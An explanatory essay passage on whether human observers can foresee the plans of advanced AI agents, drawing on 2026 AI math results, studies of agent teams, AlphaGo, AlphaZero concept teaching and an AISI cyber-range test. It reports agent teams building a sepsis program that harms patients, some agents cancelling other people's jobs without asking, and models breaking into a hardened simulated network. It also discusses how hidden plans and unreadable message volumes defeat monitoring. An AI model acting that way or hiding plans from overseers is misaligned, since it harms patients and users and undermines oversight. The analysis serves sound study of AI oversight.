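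OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company's researchers heard rumours on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. They then set agents running on a new internal model to work on all the open ones. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their own group. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that flows stay smooth and others that they can break down, so the researchers did not have to guess which was true.

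Nearly 100 agents first solved an easier problem in about 50 hours, showing that the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, can produce a singularity without any outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It encouraged groups of agents to try different approaches, used its coding agent Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group, and included these in new prompts. Partway through, it also switched to a further-trained version of the model.

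A group of about 10,000 agents found a solution on 5 September, 88 hours after the launch. In their solution, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, and a vortex forms that shrinks and speeds up without limit, although the fluid's total energy stays finite. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians wanted to prove, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out.

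If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have put in about 100 years of non-stop work. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). They said a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*

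The agents had earlier human work to build on. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, mathematicians in Madrid, had constructed singularities by combining an infinite sequence of well-behaved flows. Each flow needed only a smooth force, but the combined force could be irregular, and the prize problem required a smooth one. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's effort relied heavily on their work. So did a rival effort by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge. Alpöge works at the AI company Anthropic but collaborated with Buckmaster privately. With help from several AI models, Buckmaster and Alpöge had found a singularity in the Euler equations with a smooth force by 15 August.

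Buckmaster became suspicious when he heard that OpenAI had also used a smooth force, because he knew of almost nobody else taking that approach. He had put drafts of his work into Codex, and he told OpenAI's staff this when he asked whether the company had trained its model on them. He says he got no answer. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before publication, and says the proofs differ significantly. But it says it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Buckmaster also alleges that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, pressed for Alpöge's removal as an author of the pair's paper. Bubeck denies this.

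The dispute affects how much of the success to credit to the number of agents. A hint about which approach to try raises p, the chance that an attempt succeeds. Raising p from one in a thousand to one in a hundred cuts the number of independent attempts a group needs for an even chance of success from about 700 to about 70. Even a rumour that somebody has solved a famous problem is a hint that the problem is within reach. OpenAI's account also includes no comparison with a smaller group on the same problem, so it doesn't show how many agents the proof required. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster used AI heavily to prove that a singularity can form with no outside force, as the mathematician Terence Tao noted in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

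A solution found by many agents can also be hard to follow. Brumfiel (2026) reports in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* that two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, mathematicians said they weren't learning much from the solution. A computer had checked every step, so they could be confident that the proof worked before they understood why. Someone trying to foresee a plan rarely has such a check, and would have to follow the reasoning.

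### Groups that behave unlike their members

An observer who has tested one agent thoroughly may still misjudge a team of copies. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked both single agents and teams of a manager and eight coders to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide how many patients to miss to save money.

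With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most about 5 for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. Neither testing a single agent nor testing the team on the news task would have revealed the sepsis result.

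The coders mostly kept to their own parts of the program. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it once they noticed. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. In their statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but they explained the news results less well. Group chats and reviews of one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the manager write a safety specification. All five models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models may behave differently.

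*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares one agent serving several people with a team in which each person has their own agent, when those people share something scarce, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. On the computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, against 64% for a single Opus 5 agent. Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. Among Claude Sonnet 5 agents, the share that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents from some other companies often cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without asking, which Opus 5 agents never did.

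A team can also do better than a single agent, as in the clinic once the teams had three extra instructions. Without those instructions, Opus 5 teams booked urgent patients on time, and rebooked the patients they displaced, in 70.5% of cases, compared with 84.3% for a single agent. With them, the teams reached 95.3%. An observer who judges a group by its members may therefore expect too much or too little of it. As in the flash crash, nobody had to plan the bad results.

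### One fast mind or many ordinary ones

The formula supports Katja Grace's argument in *Superintelligence 5* that a comparable fast mind could do anything a collective could. In the time that 10,000 ordinary minds make one attempt each, a mind running 10,000 times as fast can make 10,000 attempts in a row. It also remembers its earlier attempts and doesn't need to communicate with other minds. On the Minecraft tasks, where each step depended on the one before, the fast mind would keep its full advantage while the group lost most of its advantage.

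The Navier–Stokes effort also fits Grace's view that one fast system could match a group's variety. All the agents ran on versions of one model, and much of their variety came from the different prompts that OpenAI gave them. One fast system could have worked through the same prompts in turn. But someone had to write those different prompts, and the experiment with random numbers suggests that copies may not vary much unless they receive different inputs. People with different training, by contrast, already bring different approaches to a problem.

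The argument also assumes that the fast mind exists. A company with enough chips can run 10,000 copies of a language model, but it can't use the same chips to run one copy 10,000 times as fast, because a model normally generates each token only after the one before it. For now, observers are more likely to face many copies than a single mind with the same total capacity.

Adding members may also bring diminishing returns. One participant in *Superintelligence 5* used four lists of significant advances in science and technology to estimate that output per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. The number of scientists probably grew by about as much, so on that estimate the extra scientists added nothing to total output. Another participant replied that people pick out only the top-level discoveries, and that modern ones rest on many more layers of smaller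 discoveries. He also doubted that progress would stay the same if science shrank to its size in the 1700s. The count is a weak basis for predicting what more AI agents would add, but it shows that a group can grow enormously without a matching rise in the results that outsiders notice.

### Whether communication gives a group away

A single mind can work out a plan without telling anyone, while members of a group usually have to exchange messages that an observer might read. OpenAI's researchers benefited from this kind of access when they saw the Euler solution and concluded that Navier–Stokes was the most promising problem. If the Euler agents started at the same time as the others, the researchers had about a day and a half's notice of the final result.

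No person could have read everything the agents working on Navier–Stokes wrote. The agents sent 2.7 million messages, or about eight a second, and produced about 130 billion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 740 years to read it all. Other AI systems could do the reading. Srinivasan and colleagues used a model to go through their agents' transcripts, but only after the runs had ended, to explain results they already had.

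Messages may also leave out what the observer needs to know. A coder who never ran the finished sepsis program, for example, had no failure to report. Nor does a message show what its recipient will do, since the recipient may not have seen it yet. In one of Paliskara and colleagues' tests, agents placed a group order or booking for several people. The agent that placed it had been sent one user's special request in at least 94% of completed runs, but the request had reached that agent's working context in only 47–67%. An observer who read the messages would often have expected the agent to account for a request it had not yet seen.

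A group whose members make independent attempts needs even less communication, because they don't have to exchange messages until one of them succeeds. An observer then has only the time between that success and the first action to detect the plan. A plan that many members must carry out together gives more warning, because someone has to tell them what to do.

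## Quality superintelligence and ideas people had not had

More time and more attempts help people foresee an agent's plan only if they would eventually think of it and take it seriously. An agent with better concepts can choose plans that people would never think of, or would reject if they did. A planner's concepts shape both which options it proposes and how it judges them. A chess player who thinks mainly about attacking the king will seldom propose a quiet retreat, and will probably dismiss it if someone else suggests it.

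Suppose some observers have a one in a hundred chance of thinking of the right plan, and then a one in ten chance of judging it correctly. Their chance of foreseeing it is one in a thousand. They can raise the first chance by listing more plans, but even if the list is certain to include the right one, they have only a one in ten chance of picking it out. Asking more people may not improve those odds if they all learned to judge plans from the same teachers.

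Better ideas therefore make it harder to meet both of the first two requirements for foresight, conceiving of the plan and recognising that it would work. Google described both failures after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, when it wrote that the program could find solutions that humans "either have been trained not to play or would not consider".

### AlphaGo's move 37

On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth row, near the edge of the board, where Go tradition strongly discouraged playing at that stage. Professional commentators at first assumed it was a mistake, according to Envisioning's *move 37*. A player quoted by Google Arts & Culture says the move went against all conventional teaching, and that AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human would choose it.

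AlphaGo won the game, and opinion of the move changed completely. Google DeepMind quotes Lee as saying he had thought AlphaGo was "merely a machine" until he saw the move. He concluded, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

The figure of one in ten thousand is a network's forecast, not a count of what players do in that position. The network had learned from expert games how people play, so its forecast was well informed. The same network guided AlphaGo's search, which gave each move a bonus that shrank each time the search tried it, as AlphaGo Zero's did. An untried move with a probability of 0.0001 gets a smaller bonus than a move with a probability of 0.3 until the search has tried the more probable move about 3,000 times. As Bailey points out in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, the estimated value of move 37 must have been very high to overcome such a low probability.

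AlphaGo could thus have overlooked the move for the same reason people did. Its sense of which moves were worth considering was largely human, and it differed from people mainly in how it judged the resulting positions. The commentators' reaction also suggests that the difficulty lay in judging the move rather than thinking of it, since they took it for an error even after seeing it on the board.

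Some of AlphaGo's judgement came from computation, since it searched ahead and played games out quickly to the end. A patient person could in principle do the same. One way to separate ideas from computation is to see whether people can learn the ideas and use them without a computer.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find concepts in AlphaZero that people lacked and to teach those concepts to some of the world's best players.

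AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as another list, v, and used the product v · z to measure how strongly a position shows the concept. To find a candidate, they compared a line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it had rejected. They looked for a v that satisfied

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t,

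where z⁺ comes from the preferred line and z⁻ from a rejected one. They reversed the inequality for concepts that a plan is meant to keep off the board, such as the loss of a piece. Among the lists that fitted, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which leaves most of them at zero. They used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. This favoured ideas that the program had learned late.

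Most candidates were useless or already familiar, so two tests filtered them. A candidate passed the first if an earlier version of AlphaZero initially agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the concept's positions, then improved on unseen positions after training on examples. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second test kept a candidate only if v was easier to rebuild from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. It removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than one in fifty of the original candidates.

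The human students were the grandmasters Vladimir Kramnik, Gukesh Dommaraju, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to find AlphaZero's move in a set of puzzles, four for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with the continuations AlphaZero had calculated, but without any name or description of the concept. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The published scores are anonymous:

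| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it first to a square where a black pawn could chase it away, and then to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour lures the pawn forward and weakens the black king, though it looks like a wasted move. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn had not advanced. The grandmaster understood the idea after seeing AlphaZero's analysis, and went from solving none of four puzzles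 on this concept to solving two of four.

The study was small and had no comparison group that practised on ordinary puzzles. Schut and colleagues say the players may partly have learned to look for strange moves in general. Their selection also favoured success, because the grandmasters saw only concepts that the weaker program could learn. Even so, no one taught the players to calculate faster, so whatever they gained was something a human mind can use.

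In their remaining mistakes, the players had often thought of the right move but failed to recognise that it was right. According to the 2023 version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles and then chose a different one. In one puzzle, a grandmaster considered advancing a pawn but rejected the idea because of a rook move Black could play in reply. AlphaZero had calculated the same reply, but it evaluated the rook as badly placed and kept advancing the pawn.

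Human players learn rules about what matters, such as bringing the king to safety early. AlphaZero gives less weight than they do to the value of the pieces and more to space and activity. But *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, an earlier study, showed that many familiar human concepts can be read out of the network. Much of what the grandmasters had to learn was when to set a familiar rule aside, which is probably easier than learning a wholly new idea.

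In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. They used a superhuman program to generate 58 billion alternative game patterns, about 10,000 for every move, and compared the chance of winning after the player's move with the chance after the program's. Players' decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs arrived. Moves that no one had played before became more common and were more often good.

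The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that players learned from the programs. Some may have memorised moves without knowing why they worked, which would help only in positions they had prepared. If players did learn, they had several years to do it and could consult the programs whenever they liked, while Lee had only the rest of the game to work out what move 37 was for.

### The mathematics of 2026

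Mathematics offers a test outside games, because AI systems solved problems in 2026 that specialists had worked on for decades.

One concerned 3-SAT, a puzzle about n variables that can each be true or false. A formula lists conditions such as "a is true, or b is false, or d is true", and the task is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies all of them. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, says there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) time. If c were 0.1, every ten extra variables would double this minimum time.

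In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Lance Fortnow described in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The refutation is an algorithm that runs in about 2 to the power n·log log n/√(log n) time, ignoring constants and smaller factors. For any positive constant c, this exponent is less than cn once n is large enough, so the hypothesis is false. Anthropic followed with its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which an internal Claude model discovered. The site hosting the paper carries the label "Human understanding: some parts".

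Nobody had found a refutation in 27 years, but once specialists had seen one, they could soon build simpler versions. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted proofs that aimed for simplicity instead of the fastest running time. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass produced an elementary proof in 18 pages. They say in a statement reproduced in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) that they used ChatGPT extensively but that the main ideas behind the constructions were theirs.

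People may have missed it partly because they weren't looking. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) prints a roughly two-year-old draft on why researchers believed that three other computing problems have no fast algorithms. The first reason it gives for each problem is that many people had tried to find one and failed, though it adds that this is not mathematical evidence. Past failures are weak evidence of what a searcher with different ideas will find.

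The refutation also didn't give anyone a faster way to solve real problems. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could hold. An agent can therefore have an idea that no human has had and still be unable to do anything new with it.

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture was a more extreme case. The conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on a standard approximation method is NP-hard, so probably no fast algorithm can do it. OpenAI released an AI-generated proof on 6 October 2026, along with a version verified by the proof checker Lean. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the first reactions that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years,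 sent to her husband. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", a scheme for encoding information so that a test can detect errors. She called it "alien craziness", and found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI help.

By 30 October, Aaronson was sharing a talk she had given on the proof. She had gone from bewilderment to explaining it to others in at most 24 days, though giving a talk doesn't require mastering every part of the proof.

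Human researchers were also closer to OpenAI's result than the word "alien" suggests. Dor Minzer of MIT and two doctoral students had already used a new code of their own to prove a weaker, related conjecture, the 4-to-1 Games Conjecture. According to *7年心血恐被AI抢先* (2026), an article on the Chinese site Huxiu, they rushed out a 95-page paper on 14 September after hearing rumours of OpenAI's result. Moshkovitz still thinks a proof using a more natural code may exist.

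In some cases, people had foreseen the result but not how to prove it, which is another example of Vingean uncertainty. L = BPL, another statement in the October release, means that randomness adds no power to computers with very little memory. Aaronson says its truth was never in serious doubt, and a whole community of researchers had been trying to prove it. But for another result, on building quantum operations with the help of a classical oracle, Aaronson says most researchers had expected the opposite, so they would have rejected the correct answer if someone had simply stated it.

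### Better ideas or more searching

An AI system could solve many open problems without having better ideas, by trying enough candidates and checking each one. This works especially well for counterexamples, because a single case can disprove a general claim. If AI results were mostly counterexamples, they would look more like the product of a very large search than of better ideas.

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) found that 32 of the 100 open problems mentioned most often in papers were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

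Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found a similar share in OpenAI's October release, where 78 of 372 results (21%) were counterexamples. Whether a result is a counterexample is only a rough guide to how much thought it took. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, for example, disproves a general claim with one algorithm, but finding that algorithm took much more than testing a list of candidates.

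A large volume of reasoning on each problem doesn't explain the successes in the release. Leech and colleagues report that each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average, which they estimate very roughly at 1 to 20 million tokens. A person could read that much in 50 to 1,000 hours, and a mathematician can easily spend 1,000 hours on one problem. Reading the text from the Navier–Stokes effort, by contrast, would take centuries.

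Better ideas are a plausible explanation, but not the only one. A model also draws on more of the mathematical literature than any person has read. And OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to get its 372 results, so the results include only the problems on which the model's ideas happened to work. Only ten of the proofs came with their prompts, so outsiders can't easily judge how much guidance the model received.

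### Inventing, checking and understanding

3-SAT shows why inventing a solution can be harder than recognising one. Given values for every variable, anyone can check whether the conditions hold. Finding values that satisfy them all may require trying a vast number of combinations. If plans were like this, an observer who failed to think of a plan could still see at once that it would work when shown it.

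Plans and proofs are not always so easy to assess, and one can check a proof without understanding it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls working through a manuscript by Johan Håstad for many hours as a graduate student, until he felt he had checked every step. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind the proof, he couldn't give any. He really understood the result only years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof of it. Håstad is human, so this gap between checking and understanding can arise even when the proof doesn't come from a superior mind.

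An observer who has the whole plan can check whether it would work, but foreseeing the agent's next plan requires understanding the idea behind the first, because the next one may apply that idea somewhere else. Aaronson makes a related point about the October proofs, that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in them could use those ideas to do all sorts of new things.

In Arbital's terms, the AI systems of 2026 were cognitively uncontainable for mathematicians, who had not thought of these proofs. In the cases above, the systems were not strongly uncontainable, or not for long, because specialists who saw the Exponential Time proof could soon follow and rework it. Move 37 falls in between, because experts rejected it at first and admired it later.

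All of this evidence comes from systems only somewhat better than excellent human specialists. Schut and colleagues chose top grandmasters because they suspected that only people at the frontier of human knowledge could learn what lay just beyond it. Bostrom's definition of quality superintelligence describes a much wider gap, like the one between people and chimpanzees. No amount of study would let a chimpanzee follow a plan that depends on a mortgage. Nobody knows how wide the gap can get before study stops helping people too, so we can't tell from the successes of 2026 whether it would always work.

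### Plans with no proof checker

Moshkovitz had a reason to persist with a paper that looked absurd to her, because a computer had verified a version of the proof. Without that verification, an expert with little time might reasonably have put the paper aside. If one in fifty plans that look absurd to experts is sound, an expert who dismisses all of them will be right 98% of the time but will miss every sound one.

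Even the October release could contain errors. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the results had a complete Lean certificate, and that within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. A reader who found a strange step in one of the remaining proofs had to work out whether it was a discovery or a mistake.

Go has no proof checker, but continuing the game tests a move in a similar way. The commentators could watch the stone from move 37 become useful as the game developed. Plans in business and politics are also tested by what happens next, but usually too late for rivals to respond. If a supermarket chain buys a loss-making ferry company, its rivals can see the purchase and may call it a blunder. They can't play out the next five years in advance to check, and by the time they see the results, the plan has already worked.

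An opponent who hides the plan makes this harder. The grandmasters had access to AlphaZero's full calculations, and OpenAI published its proofs. Before their lesson, the grandmasters could see the whole board and knew that each position contained something worth finding, but they found AlphaZero's move only a quarter of the time. Observers of a hidden plan would probably do worse, because they see only some of its steps, mixed with ordinary activity, and don't know which ones matter.

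Observers with access to an agent's internal workings do not have to rely on the agent to explain its concepts. Schut and colleagues found AlphaZero's concepts by comparing numbers inside the network. But they relied on a record of the lines its search had preferred and rejected, and they extracted a set of example positions without a description in words. An observer outside the company that runs an agent would have neither the numbers nor the record.

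Another AI system might supply some of the missing ideas. When Moshkovitz couldn't find clear statements of two key properties in the Unique Games paper, she asked Astra, an OpenAI model, and it pieced them together from claims throughout the text. This works if the helper is good enough to follow the plan and has no reason to mislead. The helper also needs something to read, and an observer may not have that if the plan is hidden.

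## Breadth of knowledge and facts the observer lacks

Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence do not include breadth of knowledge. But an observer, however quick or clever, can reject a plan that works because they lack one fact.

### The air conditioner

Yudkowsky gives the example of cooling a house. Someone from the tenth century would understand the problem and could suggest sensible answers, such as building somewhere cooler or leading a stream through the living room, but they would not suggest an air conditioner. According to Arbital, a sketch of one would not help them unless somebody also ran the machine or explained it.

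An air conditioner pumps a fluid round a closed loop of pipe. Indoors, the fluid is at low pressure, so it boils at room temperature and takes heat from the air. A compressor then squeezes the vapour, which makes it hotter than the air outside. In the outdoor pipes, the vapour releases heat and turns back into liquid. A valve then lowers the pressure before the fluid returns indoors.

A tenth-century builder may well have noticed that a wet cloth cools as it dries. But to understand why the machine works, he would also need to know that liquids boil at lower temperatures when the pressure falls, that squeezing a gas heats it, and that electricity can drive a motor. If he gives each of these a one in ten chance of being true and treats them as independent, he will give the whole machine a one in a thousand chance of working and reject it.

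Thinking faster would not improve those odds, because nothing he has seen favours these three claims over many false ones. He would learn more from watching a working machine for five minutes than from thinking about the drawing for years. A cleverer builder might think of compressing air in a cylinder and feeling whether it gets warm, but then he would learn the fact from the experiment.

### Arguments for and against strong uncontainability

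The twentieth century was strongly uncontainable for people in the tenth century because they lacked the facts that explain how an air conditioner works. The debate is over whether a superintelligence would be strongly uncontainable for us.

Yudkowsky argues partly from history. People in both centuries were *Homo sapiens*, so the large gap in what they could do didn't require a change of species. Every generation has lacked facts that a later one relied on, and it would be odd if ours were the first to have them all. He also argues that some domains are complicated and only partly explored. His main example is human psychology, where many of the tricks that work on people were surprising when discovered.

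Arguments on the other side start from what people do know. Chemists can rule out turning lead into gold with ordinary reagents because they have measured the rules of chemistry precisely and know how they arise from the behaviour of molecules. A weaker argument uses the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations in such an old, large universe. If faster-than-light travel were possible, civilisations could have reached us from much further away, and their absence would be harder to explain. This is slight evidence against even a superintelligence discovering how to do it.

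Such limits hold only for the methods they describe. Physicists have turned lead into gold, in minute amounts, with particle accelerators, a method the chemists' rule didn't exclude. The limits also restrict what an agent can achieve more than how it achieves it. Knowing that no thief can travel faster than light doesn't help a bank clerk decide whether a call from head office is genuine.

The historical argument has a weakness too. People in the tenth century had few precisely tested laws, but any new physics now has to agree with a huge number of existing measurements. Surprises therefore seem more likely in fields where people know the basic laws but can't work out all their consequences, such as biology, software and the human mind. Yudkowsky asks whether anyone could be closer to 20 or 80 per cent confident of having contained an AI with no rich way to communicate, and he leaves the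 question open.

### Private facts and scattered facts

An agent can know something that nobody else knows. For example, a drug company's rivals can't learn the result of its unpublished trial by reading. An agent can also combine published facts that no single person has read together. An observer could learn those facts from two specialists, but would need to know which two to ask.

The advantage of knowing facts scattered across many fields grows faster than the number of fields. An agent that knows n fields can compare n(n − 1)/2 pairs of them and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 groups of three.

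| Fields known | Pairings | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 45 | 120 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 19,600 |

Fifty specialists with one field each together know the same 50 fields as the agent in the last row, but no one specialist knows both fields in any pairing. If each person knew two fields, it would take 1,225 people to cover all 1,225 pairings.

Don Swanson, a mathematician and information scientist, showed in 1986 that such pairings can lead to real discoveries. He studied the literature on fish oil and on Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow too much in the cold. He read in some reports that Raynaud's patients had unusually thick blood and stiff red cells, and in others, which did not mention Raynaud's, that fish oil made blood thinner and red cells more flexible, as *EpiphaNet* recounts. Swanson also noticed that the patients'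 platelets tended to clump and that an ingredient of fish oil reduced clumping, according to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*. From these findings, he proposed that fish oil might help the patients.

Swanson called such findings "undiscovered public knowledge". *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* describes how he looked for pairs of literatures with no articles in common, and later found overlooked evidence linking magnesium with migraine. He was not a physician, so his advantage over the doctors is unlikely to have been a deeper knowledge of medicine.

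*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports a double-blind trial in 32 patients. The doctors gave a different reason for expecting fish oil to work, namely that its fatty acids help blood vessels respond to a shortage of blood. They may therefore have reached the idea in another way. *EpiphaNet* describes the connection between fish oil and Raynaud's as therapeutically useful.

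But most pairings lead to no discovery. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes a program that listed everything with an indirect link to Raynaud's and ranked it by the number of shared connections. Fish oil came 1,025th, and magnesium came 166th on the list for migraine. A second scoring method ranked both lower. An observer who examined one candidate a day would take nearly three years to reach fish oil.

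### Language models that join distant fields

A language model's training covers far more fields than Swanson's reading did. The unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946, shows how useful this breadth can be. The task is to place n points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős rescaled the grid to get about n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

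In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's arrangement gives at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ stays fixed. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, showed that δ can be 0.014.

Erdős's grid corresponds to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with a sequence of more complicated number systems and used theorems from algebraic number theory to show that suitable systems exist. Specialists in that field knew the theorems well, but it was a great surprise that they applied to points in a plane.

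*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) collects the reactions of nine mathematicians. Noga Alon believes everyone in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Melanie Matchett Wood and Arul Shankar, who work in number theory, had never come across it. OpenAI asked Daniel Litt to check the proof because he knew the number theory. He knew little of the problem's history but soon convinced himself that the solution was correct.

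Thomas Bloom lists four conditions that a human discoverer would have had to meet:

- spend significant time on the problem
- try seriously to disprove a conjecture that Erdős always believed
- think it worth exploring other number systems
- know enough of the relevant theory to see that existing results would finish the job

If one mathematician in ten met each condition, independently of the others, only one in 10,000 would meet all four.

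Knowledge was only part of the explanation. While looking for a counterexample, Jacob Tsimerman had thought of using ever larger number systems, but he found the idea daunting and made no progress. Sawin points out that the most natural generalisation is a trap. It uses one fixed number system, and every choice of system reproduces Erdős's old bound, so there is no sign that changing it will ever help. Bloom credits the model with great patience as well as wide knowledge.

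Google's Gemini made a similar connection in a problem about Steiner trees, which are the shortest networks joining a set of points. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad et al., 2026) reports that the model settled a conjecture that a regular simplex is always the arrangement of points with the shortest such network. The model found a way to move the points of any other arrangement onto the simplex without increasing the distance between any two of them. It then used the Kirszbraun Extension Theorem, which extends such a map from the points to the whole space, still without increasing any distance. The extended map turns the other arrangement's shortest network into one that joins the points of the simplex and is no longer than the original. The theorem comes from a part of geometry that network researchers seldom use.

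Sometimes the fact an observer lacks is the solution to the problem. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) describes a search through Erdős problems that an online database listed as open. GPT-5 found published solutions to ten of them. One followed from a paper that used different vocabulary and mentioned neither Erdős nor his problem. Another was in a brief remark between two theorems, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German.

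These are collections of successes, and people chose the problems and often guided the models. *EULER* (2026) gives some indication of what wide reading contributes by itself. It describes an AI system that looks for routes to a proof in a problem's own field, neighbouring fields and distant ones. Retrieval from distant fields resolved 8 tasks, while the full system resolved 13. According to the paper, a link between fields can look convincing and still prove nothing about the original problem.

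### A hardened network with no planted way in

All of those facts were already in print. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has since reported a case in which models discovered new facts themselves. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), AISI announced that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network. AISI had deliberately built a weak path into its earlier test networks for models to find, but not into this one.

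AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The models had to gain administrative control of the part that held the fictional company's research. They received this objective and no human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, and Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, give these results:

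| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (older) | None | – | – |

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI tested the models without their cyber safeguards. The network had automated protection, but no person or AI monitored it or responded to the intrusion. One standard set of protections was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked recent security updates. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Unlike most companies' networks, the test network was small and had no real users or cloud services. But AISI noted that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide might have improved the models' results.

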